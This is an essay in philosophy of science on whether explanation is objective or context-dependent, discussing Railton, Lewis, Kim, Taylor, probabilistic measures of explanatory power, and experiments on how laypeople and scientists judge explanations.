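The researchers in Philadelphia learned part of how the outbreak came about when they found the bacterium. Many realists think every explanation works like this. In their view, the facts about what depends on what are fixed, an explanation reports some of these facts, and context affects only which ones are worth reporting.

In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) called a full report the *ideal explanatory text*. For an event with causes, this text covers every link in the causal network that led to the event, the mechanism at each link, and the laws involved, with their derivation from deeper theory. It covers every level of description, so if a chemical process consists of atomic processes, it includes both. If an outcome was a matter of chance, the text gives its probability and includes the fact that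 it happened. If time had no beginning, or is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long.

Nobody will ever write such a text, and Railton asked whether it was preposterous to call it an ideal. He answered that scientists aim to be able, in principle, to supply any part of it, and that they divide the work. A chemist may not care where her reagents came from, but a cosmologist wants to know how such substances originated, a geologist how they spread over the earth, and a historian how people came into contact with them.

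A statement conveys *explanatory information* to the extent that it would help someone answer questions about the text. "This muon decayed because it was unstable" conveys a little, because it implies that the particle had a disposition to decay and that nothing struck it. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys more, and a physics textbook that derives the rate of decay conveys far more. Railton could therefore agree with Scriven that people explain things without citing laws, while also agreeing with Hempel that science aims to find them.

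In one of Railton's examples, a healthy milkweed plant has a 0.9999 probability of surviving the next 24 hours. Spraying it with herbicide reduces this to 0.05, but the plant survives. In a similar case, van Fraassen denied that the spray explains the survival, because it favoured the plant's death. Railton included the spray in the explanation, because without it we would be wrong about how likely the plant was to survive. But he was reluctant to call the spray a cause of the survival, and hardly anyone would say that the plant survived *because* somebody sprayed it. So a fact can belong in the complete text even if it would be wrong to cite it after "because".

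Railton held that the amount of information a statement provides does not depend on its actual audience. He treated the question of whether people in a given context regard something as explanatory as a matter of pragmatics. To measure information, he imagined a standard reader who understands all the terms in the ideal text but knows nothing about its structure or details, and asked how much a statement would reduce this reader's uncertainty. He admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of this kind of information. Under his definition, even the remark that the ideal text contains more than a hundred English words counts as explanatory. He could not exclude it by ruling out information about the text's form, because some such information, such as that the text is probabilistic, is explanatory, so he accepted the remark as an explanation of the very poorest kind.

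### One crash, three questions

Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history contains everything the event depends on, directly or through a series of steps. Roughly, one event depends on another if, without the second, the first would not have happened or would have been much less likely.

Lewis's main example is a car crash. Its causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. One person says the cause was the bald tyre, another says it was the driver's drunkenness, and a third says it was the bad upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thought that all three could agree about the causal history, and that they disagree only about which part matters most for some inquiry.

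Suppose a tyre fitter, a magistrate and a social worker each ask why a car crashed. On Railton's account, one text contains all three answers. The fitter wants the part about rubber and ice, the magistrate wants the part about what the driver did that evening, and the social worker wants the part about the driver's childhood. On Lewis's account, "The driver was drunk" gives each of them true information about the crash's causal history. The magistrate needs this information, but it doesn't help the fitter, and the social worker may already know it.

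Lewis listed seven ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false, there may be too little of it, or the speaker may have been guessing. The hearer may already know it, may want to know something else, or may be unable to follow or believe it. The speaker may also leave the hearer's mistakes uncorrected. Lewis pointed out that the same faults can occur when someone describes the trains and trams of Melbourne. He concluded that explanation has no special pragmatics of its own. If he is right, much of what Achinstein said about good explanations applies to giving information of any kind.

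He took the same view of the idea that a good explanation shows that an event was to be expected or resulted from familiar processes. He compared this to thinking that every good explanation of current events reveals a CIA plot. If there was a plot, we should tell a person who is interested in such plots, but telling him what he hopes to hear has no merit when it is false.

Information about a causal history need not name a cause. If a CIA agent was present when an ambassador dropped dead, learning that the agent's presence was a coincidence is informative. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" tells us something, because he rules out, for example, the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants who sell it secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug.

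This led Lewis to reject Hempel's comparison of an incomplete causal statement to a note about hidden treasure. In that comparison, the note alone gives you none of the treasure, which you then find all at once. Lewis compared causal information instead to treasure that a shipwreck has scattered across the sea floor. Each coin is worth having and is also a clue to where others may lie, but nobody will find them all. A deductive argument from laws gives one set of causes that were jointly sufficient for the event. If the hearer already takes all of these causes for granted, a single well-chosen fact would be a better answer.

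Lewis also held that a why-question containing "rather than" asks how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also part of the causal history of his visit, but it would be the wrong answer, because it would have been part of the history of a visit to any of the others too.

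Lewis could therefore say that we can explain why a uranium nucleus decayed, but not why it decayed rather than remaining intact.

### Kim on what makes an explanation correct

According to Taylor's *Against explanatory realism* (2017), Kim held in 1988 that an explanation connects a statement that one event occurred with a statement that another did. The explanation is correct because the first event stands in some objective relation to the second, just as a belief is true because it represents the facts correctly. Causation is the main example of such a relation, though Kim allowed for others. He argued that it would be odd to be a realist about causation but not about explanation, because people naturally take the two to go together.

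Kim's condition solves the flagpole problem, because the shadow depends on the pole and not the reverse. It does not solve Davidson's problem about the hurricane, because the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* did cause the catastrophe. The condition may be necessary for a correct explanation, but a realist also has to say which facts about the cause are relevant.

Kim used his realism to argue for the principle of *explanatory exclusion*, that no event has two complete and independent explanations. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

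1. A complete causal explanation of an event cites a sufficient cause of it.
2. If two such explanations are both correct and are independent of each other, the event has two independent sufficient causes.
3. Events do not have two independent sufficient causes.
4. Therefore two complete and independent explanations of one event cannot both be correct.

In a passage in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim said that the principle is plausible on any model of explanation, unless we regard explanations as mere fictions or instruments.

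The fitter, the magistrate and the social worker each want only a partial explanation, so the principle does not make them rivals. It also allows complete explanations that cite causes at different times. The state of the road and the car a minute before the crash may have been sufficient for it, and so may their state a second before. But the earlier state produced the crash by producing the later one, so the two explanations are not independent.

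Kim was mainly interested in the mind. Suppose someone raises her arm because she has decided to vote, and events in her brain are also sufficient to make the arm rise. If the decision is some of those events, the two explanations are not independent. If it is something more, the brain events seem to leave it no causal role. Kim used this reasoning to support the view that mental states are physical states.

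A common reply is that the two explanations explain different things. Perhaps the brain events explain why her arm rose and the decision explains why she voted. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, examine several versions of this reply and find none of the standard ones entirely successful. But they argue that Kim can keep the principle only if he stops criticising *non-reductive physicalism*, roughly the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them.

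The third step is also open to doubt. If two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned the forest down, the fire seems to have two independent sufficient causes. One could insist that a complete explanation must mention both matches, but then citing a sufficient cause does not always give a complete explanation. Either way, exclusion depends on a claim about how causes work. Realists who reject that claim can still hold that every correct explanation reports an objective relation.

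### Explanations that seem to report no dependence

Taylor argues that many good explanations do not report a *determinative* relation, meaning one through which one thing is responsible for another, as in causation and grounding. According to *strong* explanatory realism, which she attributes to Kim, an explanation must identify something responsible for what it explains. According to *weak* explanatory realism, which extends Lewis's view beyond causes, an explanation can give any information about what is responsible, including information about what is not responsible.

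She looks for counterexamples among the kinds of explanation that people regularly give in science, law, medicine and other professions. In 2021, a defender of realism replied to most of them, claiming only that every explanation provides information about something responsible for what we want to explain, not that all such information explains it.

**Analogy.** Someone might explain why a furnace keeps a house at 68°F by comparing it to a person trying to satisfy a desire, with the thermostat setting as the desire. Scientists use analogies too, as when Darwin compared natural selection to the choices of pigeon breeders. Taylor objects that the processes in a person's brain are nothing like those in a furnace, so the analogy does not identify what keeps the temperature steady. Realists reply that the analogy does convey that the mechanism responds to changes in its surroundings in a way that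 maintains its setting. If the furnace switched on and off at random, the analogy would be false and would explain nothing. This is a good reply, because an analogy can describe what a mechanism does without describing its parts.

**Rules.** A referee sends off a footballer for a deliberately harmful late tackle. Taylor says we can explain this just by citing the rule that players who do this must be sent off. The rule did not cause the sending-off, and in some contexts adding that the referee enforced the rule would not improve the explanation. But suppose the referee did not see the tackle and sent the player off for something else. The player still broke the rule, but that is not why he was sent off. So the explanation is correct only if the referee enforced the rule, which speakers usually leave unsaid. If someone asks instead why it was *correct* to send the player off, the rule may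 be the whole answer, but then it grounds the correctness of the decision.

**Statistics.** The American counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated. Taylor takes this example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The explanation is that extreme results are more common in small samples. Suppose everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the disease in a given year. A county of 1,000 people will usually have no cases, but a single case gives it a rate ten times the average. A county of a million people will have about 100 cases, and its rate will seldom be more than a fifth above or below the average. Taylor points out that this explanation does not identify what causes anyone's cancer.

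The realist reply in 2021 was that there is nothing here to explain. On this view, people are puzzled because they assume that living in a small county affects the risk of cancer, and the statistical rule removes this assumption. This concedes too much, because it is fair to ask why the extreme rates occur in small counties, and the rule explains why. A realist would do better to say that the pattern depends on the size of the counties. If the small counties had a million inhabitants each, their rates would be much closer to the average. This dependence is objective, though it is hard to say whether it is causation, grounding or something else.

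The volume of an ideal gas shrinks in proportion as it cools, and would reach zero at −273.15°C. At any lower temperature the gas would have a negative volume, which is impossible. Taylor takes this reductio ad absurdum to explain why there is a lowest temperature, although the gas law neither causes nor grounds that fact. One realist reply is that the law limits the possible histories of any gas as it cools, and so provides information about causes. Another is that the physical facts that rule out a colder gas also ground the fact that there isn't one.

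A simpler response is to question whether the argument about volume explains why there is a lowest temperature. In the kinetic theory, the temperature of an ideal gas measures the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and there is a lowest temperature because kinetic energy cannot fall below zero. The argument about volume gives us an excellent reason to believe that there is a limit, but a reason to believe something need not explain it. We can calculate a pole's height from its shadow, for example, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Taylor replies that showing that something could not be otherwise explains why it is so. This counts too many proofs as explanations, since a proof that something is impossible may start from one of its consequences.

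**Chance.** Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and gets no heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, then tosses it another 20 times and gets at least one head. If the tosses are truly random, the same facts about the coin and the number of tosses explain both results. Taylor does not consider this a counterexample, because a realist can say that causes sometimes only make their effects possible or probable. But she argues that a realist cannot say the same of grounds, because most philosophers who use the notion of grounding hold that a ground guarantees what it grounds. The 2021 reply left these cases aside. Lewis's distinction removes some of the difficulty, because it lets us explain each result without explaining why it occurred rather than the other.

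Taylor suggests that the most promising view is *explanatory pluralism*, on which some explanations succeed by reporting what is responsible for the explanandum and others succeed in other ways. Pluralism would undermine some arguments in metaphysics. For instance, Paul Audi argues that every explanation reports some kind of determination and that some explanations are not causal, so there must be a non-causal kind of determination, which he calls grounding. This argument fails if some explanations report no determination.

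The realist replies work better for weak realism than for strong realism, but weak realism risks becoming trivial. Lewis considered a collapsing star that stops collapsing because any further collapse would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law that forbids certain particles from sharing the same state. Nothing pushes back against the collapse. Lewis said that we still learn something about the causal history of the stopping, namely that it had no causes apart from those of the collapse itself. Taylor thinks it more straightforward to call this explanation non-causal. If the absence of further causes counts as causal information, it is hard to think of an explanation that would refute the thesis that all explanations of events are causal. However, whether we call the explanation causal may not matter to the dispute about context, because the exclusion principle ruled out further collapse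 regardless of who asked for an explanation.

### Can selection be kept out of "explains"?

Nobody could understand an event by reading an infinitely long text, so if an explanation has to make something clear to somebody, the complete text explains nothing. Lewis answered that we can have more or less of an explanation, and that to understand an event may just be to have explanatory information about it. A magistrate who received the whole history of the crash at once would be unable to find the part she needed. On Lewis's view, that is a fault in how someone gave her the information, as it would be if she had asked when her train left and they had handed her a complete timetable.

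Lloyd and Anderson object that we can consult the ideal text only through current theories. They conclude that people's prior views about objectivity determine whether they find the idea attractive.

The text does, however, help make sense of how people correct themselves. Railton later wrote that if our theory omits a relevant factor, it is wrong "now and always" about why a system behaves as it does. He noted that the price of a slave in colonial Havana on a certain date does not change as the archives decay.

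Realists have a harder time showing that selection is no part of what "explains" means. According to Lewis, the birth of the driver's grandmother belongs to the causal history of the crash, so someone who mentions it gives true explanatory information. Yet "The car crashed because the driver's grandmother was born" sounds false, not just unhelpful. Beebee faced the same difficulty with the people who did not water Flora's orchids. Lewis declined to settle whether true but useless information should be called an "explanation", and observed that people will gladly say either. That is reasonable if we want to know what explanatory information is about, but it leaves open what "because" means.

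A realist might try to exclude such cases by requiring that an explanation cite something that made a difference, and this works for some of them. Suppose Suzy throws a rock that breaks a window, and a raindrop knocks the rock very slightly off its path on the way. The raindrop is part of the chain of events that led to the damage, but the window would have broken without it, so the requirement excludes it. The same requirement does not exclude the grandmother, because without her there would have been no driver and no crash.

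Lewis's treatment of contrasts does better. Suppose we ask why the car crashed at the corner rather than getting round it safely. The grandmother's birth is a wrong answer because it would have been part of the history of a safe journey too. Lewis's love of trains fails to explain why he chose Melbourne for the same reason. The driver's drunkenness is a good answer because it would not have helped him get round the corner. Here the question selects the alternatives, and the histories of the crash and the safe journey determine which answers are right. If people usually have such a contrast in mind when they say "because", selection does affect what they mean. A realist can accept this if interests determine only which question someone is asking and the world determines the answer.

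## Ordinary talk of explanatory power, tested since 2011

Whether selection is part of what "because" means is a question about language, and both sides of the dispute appeal to what people say. Five kinds of sentence matter most.

A realist can take the sentence "The moon explains the tides" almost as it stands. It mentions no audience, and it needs only a small expansion to say that the tides are explained by the fact that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side. An epistemic account has to treat the sentence as shorthand. Faye, in *Explanation Explained*, holds that people explain things and facts do not, so "one fact explains another" is short for "somebody's explanation concerns those facts." The grammar does not settle which account is right, because we also say that a fingerprint proves who was in a room, and that kind of proof depends on what else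 the police know.

The sentence "She explained it badly" fits Achinstein's account, which starts from the act of explaining. A realist has to add that the verb has more than one use. There is some evidence that it does, since ice may explain a crash, but only people explain things badly, patiently or to a class.

Someone who sees post piling up next door and hears that the neighbours may be on holiday might say, "That would explain it." The speaker can tell that a holiday would remove the puzzle without knowing whether the neighbours are on one, which suits an epistemic account. But the holiday explains the post only if the neighbours are in fact away, however convinced the speaker is. An epistemic account therefore has to add a requirement of truth, and a realist has to add Hempel's notion of a potential explanation.

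When someone says that a cat is a better explanation of a noise than a burglar, "better" may just mean "more likely to be true". In other cases it means that an explanation is clearer or accounts for more. Epistemic accounts directly provide a scale for ranking explanations, such as how much they reduce surprise or how useful they are. A realist has to add one, as Lewis and Railton did with the amount of information an explanation gives about causes.

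The fifth sentence, "Newton's theory explains the tides", is harder for realists when the speaker thinks the theory is false.

Craver's case for treating the ontic sense of "explain" as primary rests partly on sentences like the one about the moon. One test for whether a word has more than one sense is whether using it once in both senses sounds odd. "She caught a bus and a cold" sounds like a joke, and so does "The lecturer and the sodium ions explained the pulse". Fensholt (2017), in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, grants Craver's assumptions about language but argues that tests for which sense is primary count against the ontic one. Even if she is right, this does little harm to realism, because a word's secondary sense can still refer to something real, as the computer sense of "mouse" does.

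### Theories that people know are false

Around 1900, astronomers could say that Newton's theory explained many planetary motions while agreeing that it conflicted with a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Van Fraassen collected similar cases. People say that Bohr's theory of the atom explained hydrogen's spectrum and that Lorentz's theory explained why moving clocks run slow, though they accept neither theory. He concluded that "this theory explains that fact" does not imply that the theory is true, or even that it fits everything we observe.

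"We have an explanation" implies more, because we say it only if we find the theory acceptable. But van Fraassen argued that this does not require the theory to be true either. We can say without contradiction that Newton had an explanation of the tides and that his theory is incorrect. If having an explanation meant having a true theory, this would be a contradiction, since a theory that was true then would be true now.

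Van Fraassen also suggested a reply on the realist's behalf, that having an explanation means having a theory that explains and that one is *entitled to believe* true. Newton was entitled to believe his theory, so he had an explanation. But this reply doesn't cover a physicist today who says that Newton's theory explains the tides, because she isn't entitled to believe the theory.

A realist can often say that she is crediting the theory for the part it got right. In Bohr's theory, the electron in a hydrogen atom can move only in certain orbits, and its energy in orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. When the electron drops from orbit 3 to orbit 2, the atom emits red light with an energy of 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts. Later physicists gave up the orbits but kept the energy levels. On this reading, the energy levels explain the red light, and Bohr's theory explains it to the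 extent that it describes those levels correctly.

The same reply doesn't work for Lorentz, who attributed the slowing of clocks to their motion through an ether. There is no ether, so his theory gives a correct formula for the slowing but no correct account of what produces it. The realist has to say that the theory is only a potential explanation, meaning that it *would* explain the slowing if it were true.

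Another piece of usage supports this. "Lorentz's theory explains the slowing, though the theory is false" is an ordinary remark, but "Moving clocks run slow because they move through the ether, though there is no ether" is a contradiction. Speakers can credit a false theory with explaining, but they cannot give its explanation as their own without committing themselves to its truth. Van Fraassen comes close to conceding this when he reads "theory T explains F" as "there are facts that explain F relative to T". The phlogiston theory explained burning by the release of phlogiston, but the release of phlogiston is not a fact.

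### Measuring power by surprise

Since talk of explanatory power is a matter of degree, several philosophers have tried to measure it. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, start from the same idea as Gärdenfors, that explanations reduce surprise. A geologist, for example, accepts a prehistoric earthquake as the explanation of deformed layers of rock to the extent that such layers would be less surprising if there had been an earthquake. They define the power of a hypothesis h with respect to a fact e as

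[P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)],

where the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, or the degrees it would be rational for them to have. The result is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to e, and −1 if h rules e out.

Schupbach and Sprenger prove that only this formula satisfies seven conditions that they find plausible. One is that the better h explains e, the worse it explains the denial of e. They also argue that their formula does better than an older measure by I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(e | h)/P(e). Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of particles in a liquid, by the impact of molecules. Good's measure gives Einstein's hypothesis the same score for explaining Brownian motion alone as for explaining Brownian motion together with the mating season of the American green tree frog. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure gives a lower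 score when the mating season is added.

Suppose two geologists, Rosa and Ivo, both assign probability 0.3 to an ancient earthquake (h) and think an earthquake would deform the rock (e) with probability 0.9. Rosa thinks the probability of deformed rock without an earthquake is only 0.2, while Ivo thinks it is 0.8.

| | Rosa | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| P(e) | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83 |
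| P(h given e) | 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66 | 0.27/0.83 ≈ 0.33 |
| P(h given not-e) | 0.03/0.59 ≈ 0.05 | 0.03/0.17 ≈ 0.18 |
| Power of h | about 0.86 | about 0.30 |

The same earthquake therefore has much more explanatory power relative to Rosa's beliefs than to Ivo's. This need not trouble a realist, because Rosa and Ivo disagree about geology. If rock seldom deforms without an earthquake, Ivo's belief is wrong, and so is his figure of 0.30.

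A third geologist, Mei, agrees with Rosa about how often rock deforms with and without earthquakes, but she already gives this earthquake a probability of 0.9. For her, P(e) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, the same as for Ivo, so the power is again 0.30. Her score differs from Rosa's only because she more strongly expected to find deformed layers. Surprise is relative to prior beliefs in this way, but it would be odd for Mei to say that the earthquake explains the layers less well than Rosa thinks. This suggests that ordinary talk of explanatory power is not only about surprise.

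The measure does not make *explaining* relative. Schupbach and Sprenger apply it only to hypotheses that would explain e if they were true, and they take no position on what makes a hypothesis explanatory. All three geologists can agree that an earthquake would explain the layers.

### When nothing is surprising any more

Schupbach and Sprenger, like van Fraassen and Gärdenfors, face a problem when the explanandum is already certain. If P(e) is 1, P(h | not-e) is undefined, and so is their score. They avoid this by assuming that nobody is completely certain of anything except logical truths. Eva and Stern (2017) point out in *Causal Explanatory Power* that being certain of the explanans also causes trouble. We know that the stock market crashed in 1929 and that the Great Depression followed. A crash we are sure of cannot raise the probability of anything, yet we still ask how far it explains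 the Depression.

They therefore replace a person's actual beliefs with the probabilities that a causal account of the situation gives us reason to adopt. Suppose a tornado has a probability of 0.05, and a weather vane breaks with probability 0.75 if there is a tornado and 0.005 if there isn't. Schupbach and Sprenger's formula then gives the tornado an explanatory power of about 0.97. Someone who watched the tornado break the vane can still accept that figure, because it measures how much the tornado *would* have reduced surprise at the break.

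This solves the problem of certainty but sets aside too much of what we know. Eva and Stern illustrate this with birth-control pills, which can cause thrombosis (a blood clot) but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 women who take the pills get thrombosis and that none who take them become pregnant. Half of the women who don't take them become pregnant. Thrombosis affects 3 in 1,000 of the pregnant women and 1 in 1,000 of the others, an average of 2 in 1,000. The two effects of the pills cancel out, so learning that Suzy took them would not make her thrombosis less surprising. But if we know that she has never been pregnant, the pills doubled her risk and seem to explain her thrombosis well. Eva and Stern amend the measure to account for such background knowledge.

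They conclude that how far one event explains another depends on what we know, but how strongly it influences the other does not. Their own changes make this less clear. They allow the probabilities to come from either the true causal laws or our assumptions about them, such as those we read in a textbook. If we use the true laws, only the choice of which facts to hold fixed remains relative. A realist could include these facts in the question, asking how far the pills explain thrombosis *in a woman who was never pregnant*, and the answer would then be the same for everyone.

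### What the formula leaves out

Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, doubt that probabilities alone can measure power, whoever's probabilities they are. They do think that some explanations are more powerful than others. If people in a trial give up fried food and heart disease falls by 10 per cent, a theory on which it should have fallen by between 9 and 11 per cent explains the result better than one on which it should have fallen by between 2 and 20. But they find four kinds of case that the existing measures handle badly:

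- *Earlier causes*: A window breaks because a baseball hit it at 65 miles an hour. If we add that you threw the ball, we have explained more, but the score cannot rise, because your throw affects the window only through the ball.
- *Causes that interfere with each other*: Suppose that smoking and asbestos each raise the risk of cancer, but raise it less when someone is exposed to both. If Jones was exposed to both and has cancer, mentioning only the smoking gets a higher score than telling the whole truth.
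- *Facts that explain nothing*: An effect can raise the probability of its cause more than anything that explains the cause does.
- *Irrelevant additions*: Schupbach and Sprenger's formula penalises adding the frogs to what Einstein has to explain, but not adding them to his hypothesis.

Roche and Sober accept that Schupbach and Sprenger avoid the third problem by considering only hypotheses that would explain e if true. They object that this is a stipulation and that an adequate measure should itself give non-explanations a low score. That seems too demanding, since a scale for weighing letters does not have to tell letters from other things. But the restriction means that nobody can use the measure to define explanation. Given the sun's elevation, a flagpole's shadow would get the highest possible score for explaining the pole's height, as it did for favouring in van Fraassen's ranking.

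The baseball case bears more directly on the dispute about context. Roche and Sober recognise that some readers will say that whether the longer answer is more powerful depends on our interests, and they have some sympathy with this. But they are still drawn to the view that explanations that go further back are often more powerful. *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* treats the matter as a conflict between two things we value in a causal explanation, which are that it tells us about the event's causal history and that it would enable us to predict the event if we had not known of it. If "power" covers both, people who agree on all the facts can still rank two explanations differently because they weigh the two virtues differently.

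### Balls from two urns

In *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach (2010) tested whether the measures match people's judgments. He interviewed 26 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each saw two urns, A with 30 black and 10 white balls and B with 15 black and 25 white. Schupbach chose an urn by tossing a coin, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time without putting them back. After each draw, the student marked on a line how well "urn A" explained the results so far, from extremely poorly to extremely well, and then did the same for "urn B", which gave 520 ratings in all. The students also estimated the relevant probabilities, so Schupbach could compare their ratings with each measure's scores. If the first ball was black, for example, Schupbach and Sprenger's measure gives urn A a power of 0.4 and urn B about −0.36.

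On a scale from −1 to 1, the students' ratings typically differed from Schupbach and Sprenger's scores by about 0.34 (root-mean-square). The difference was 0.36 for an older measure by Karl Popper and 0.93 for one by David Glass that treats explanatory power as how well a hypothesis coheres with the facts. Schupbach thought the students weren't just reporting how probable each urn was, because their ratings were on average 0.095 below those probabilities (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) but only 0.015 below his and Sprenger's scores.

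This is weaker support than it sounds. An average gap near zero shows only that ratings that were too high and too low balanced out. The typical gap for the plain probabilities was 0.33, slightly smaller than for Schupbach and Sprenger's measure. When Schupbach used the true probabilities instead of the students' estimates, Popper's measure came closest overall. He also treated the 520 ratings as independent in his statistical tests, though they came from only 26 people.

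The experiment shows that ratings of explanatory power follow probabilities fairly closely when little else is involved. The students had just watched the balls come out of the urn, so they were certain of what they were explaining. They still rated the explanations without difficulty, which supports Eva and Stern's view that people consider what they would have had reason to expect.

### Explanations that nobody understands

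Many philosophers think that a correct account can be an explanation even if it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Somebody raised this idea at a meeting of about forty people interested in mechanisms, using the example of a vast computer simulation. Only one person defended the view that an explanation must produce understanding.

In *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (2014), Waskan, Harmon, Horne and colleagues had laypeople and scientists read about a scientist who posts a model of the origin of gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from space. In one version, the model makes their origin intelligible to other scientists. In another, it could do so but has not, and in a third, it is too complex for anyone ever to understand. Participants then said whether the model was an explanation at all, which the researchers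 kept separate from whether it was a good one. Both groups required an explanation to actually make its subject intelligible to someone.

This is good evidence against the philosophers' claim that everyone would call the simulation an explanation. It is less clear that an account must actually be understood, rather than just be understandable, to count as an explanation, because in one experiment 27 per cent of those who read about the understandable model took it to be too complex. If actual understanding is required, a correct account in a sealed envelope becomes an explanation only when somebody opens the envelope and understands it.

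That result favours Bechtel over Craver on how people use the noun "explanation", at least when they apply it to models. It does not show that people think explaining in general depends on understanding. The participants were judging a model a scientist had posted, and they could consistently have said that whatever causes the bursts explained them before there were any scientists. They required that some expert understand the model, but not that they understand it themselves, so the finding does not suggest that the same model is an explanation for one reader and not for another.

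### Useful explanations

In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) studied context more directly. In their first experiment, 412 people recruited online read about 16 invented organisms and artefacts. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the surface of the ocean by day. Participants rated an explanation of why it rises on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation could be *mechanistic* (light-seeking receptors control its motion), *teleological* (rising helps it to replenish its oxygen), *formal* (it is a glenta, and glentas rise) or *circular* (some things can rise).

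Everyone had the same information about the glenta. What differed was what they expected to do next. Some knew that they would have to predict whether another organism rises from the kind of thing it is, some from what causes its behaviour, and some from what it needs. Others had no further task. The average ratings were:

| Task | Mechanistic | Teleological | Formal | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
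| Predict from kind | 7.46 | 7.27 | 4.03 | 2.04 |
| Predict from causes | 7.44 | 6.57 | 3.64 | 1.85 |
| Predict from function | 6.64 | 7.49 | 3.52 | 1.97 |
| No further task | 6.76 | 7.22 | 3.04 | 1.63 |

People who were going to reason from causes rated mechanistic explanations higher than did people who were going to reason from functions, and the reverse held for teleological explanations. A second experiment had a similar result. Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.29 among people asked to identify causal origins and 6.19 among those asked to identify functions.

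Earlier studies had not isolated usefulness in this way. Vasilyeva and colleagues report that Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) found that changing the background conditions of a sequence of events affected how often people gave mechanistic or teleological explanations of it. But the change also gave people different background knowledge, and a realist would expect people who believe different things about the events to explain them differently. Other experiments changed the contrast class, so people were answering different questions.

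Vasilyeva and colleagues take their results to support pragmatic accounts. The results do show that usefulness affects how good an explanation seems, as Harding and colleagues' model of speakers and listeners would lead us to expect. A later review, *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023), also finds that people are more satisfied with explanations that they think will help them learn something useful. But the effect of the task was small. In Vasilyeva and colleagues' first experiment, it changed the average ratings of mechanistic and teleological explanations by less than a point, while circular explanations stayed near the bottom whatever the task. Participants were also told to rate how good an explanation was, not whether it was true. Lewis could accept all these results, since on his view the task determines only which part of an event's causal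 history is worth giving.

### What judgments about a word can settle

*Non-philosophers' Judgements of Metaphysical Explanations are Context-Sensitive* extends this research to explanations of what makes something the case, rather than what causes it. It notes that many have inferred from experiments on causal explanation that whether one thing causally explains another depends on context. The experiments alone are not enough to establish this. People call a 20-kilogram suitcase heavy at an airport and light on a lorry, though its weight is the same. If "good explanation" works like "heavy", ratings will vary with context even though the relation behind them does not.

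Ratings can also vary because people draw different conclusions about the facts. Suppose one disease causes a fever and another causes a fever and a rash. A patient has a fever, and nobody has mentioned a rash. Even when the two diseases are equally common, people tend to prefer the one that doesn't cause a rash, which psychologists had described as a robust bias. Stephan (2023) ran six experiments with 2,200 participants and found that the bias was less robust than claimed. It depended partly on how easily people thought someone would have noticed the unobserved symptom. If a rash would have been obvious, silence about it is evidence that there was none, and the preference is reasonable. People may then be making an ordinary inference about the patient rather than applying a special standard for explanations.

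Even if everyone used "explains" in the same way in every context, that would not prove realism. Before Einstein, people said that two distant events happened at the same time without adding "relative to this frame of reference", and nobody thought the statement was incomplete. Physicists discovered that simultaneity is relative by studying light and motion, not how people talk. Similarly, "A explains B" has a two-place form, but explanation could still be relative to context.

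Usage is better evidence of what a word means, and some of the accounts make claims about meaning. Gärdenfors's account and the original version of Halpern and Pearl's imply that Alice's trip to Rome does not explain her tan to Bob if he already knew about the trip. An experiment could keep the trip, the weather and the question the same, vary only what Bob knows, and ask people whether it is *true* that Alice is tanned because she was in Rome. If they said yes regardless of what Bob knew, those accounts would describe what is worth telling Bob rather than what "because" means.

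## Whether standards of explanation are independent of us, since 2015

An experiment on Alice's tan could at most show what people mean by "because". Suppose it did, and everyone agreed that explaining an event means citing a cause that made a difference to it. We could still ask what makes this the right standard, and whether it would have been right if human beings had been different. Franklin-Hall compares this to ethics, where two people can agree that lying is wrong but disagree about whether its wrongness is an objective fact. Similarly, two philosophers can agree that germs explain the spread of a disease but disagree about whether it is an objective fact that they do.

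### Two tests for an objective standard

Franklin-Hall counts as realists those who think that at least one standard of correct explanation is fully objective. Such a standard has to pass two tests:

- *Content* (she says "substance"): What the standard demands of an explanation must not depend on our concepts, capacities, knowledge or interests. "An explanation is whatever gives people a feeling of insight" plainly fails. "What explains an event is the broadest regularity covering it that a human language can express" fails less obviously, because it mentions human languages.
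- *Status*: Whatever makes the standard the right one must not depend on those things either.

The standard "What explains an event is a cause that made a difference to it" mentions nobody, so it passes the content test, provided that making a difference is itself independent of us. But it fails the status test if it is right *because* people want to control events and such causes let them do so. In that case, whether bad brakes made a difference to a crash is still a fact about the car, but if people had cared only about keeping records of the past, another standard would have been right, and perhaps the brakes would not have explained the crash.

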